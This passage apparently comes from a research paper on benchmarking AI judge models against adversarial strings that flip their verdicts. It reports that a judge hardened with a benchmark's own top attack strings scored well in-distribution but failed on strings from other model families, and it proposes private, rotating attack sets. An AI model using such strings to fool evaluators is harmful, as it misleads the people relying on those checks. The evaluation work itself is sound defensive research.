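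Developers may also tune an evaluator to whatever the report measures, which can produce excellent scores that don't carry over to other attacks. Li and colleagues hardened Omni-Judge with the ten strings that had individually flipped the most prompts. Its false acceptance rate was then 1.25% on the pool those strings came from, which would make the problem look solved if reported alone, but 98.17% on strings from other model families.

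Reporting several lines makes this harder, but it doesn't prevent a developer from training on the test's own attacks. To guard against that, the report needs attacks from a source the developer hasn't used, and a public benchmark needs some private attacks that are replaced from time to time. Replacing them makes scores from different years less comparable, so the organisers would have to rerun a few older evaluators on each new set.
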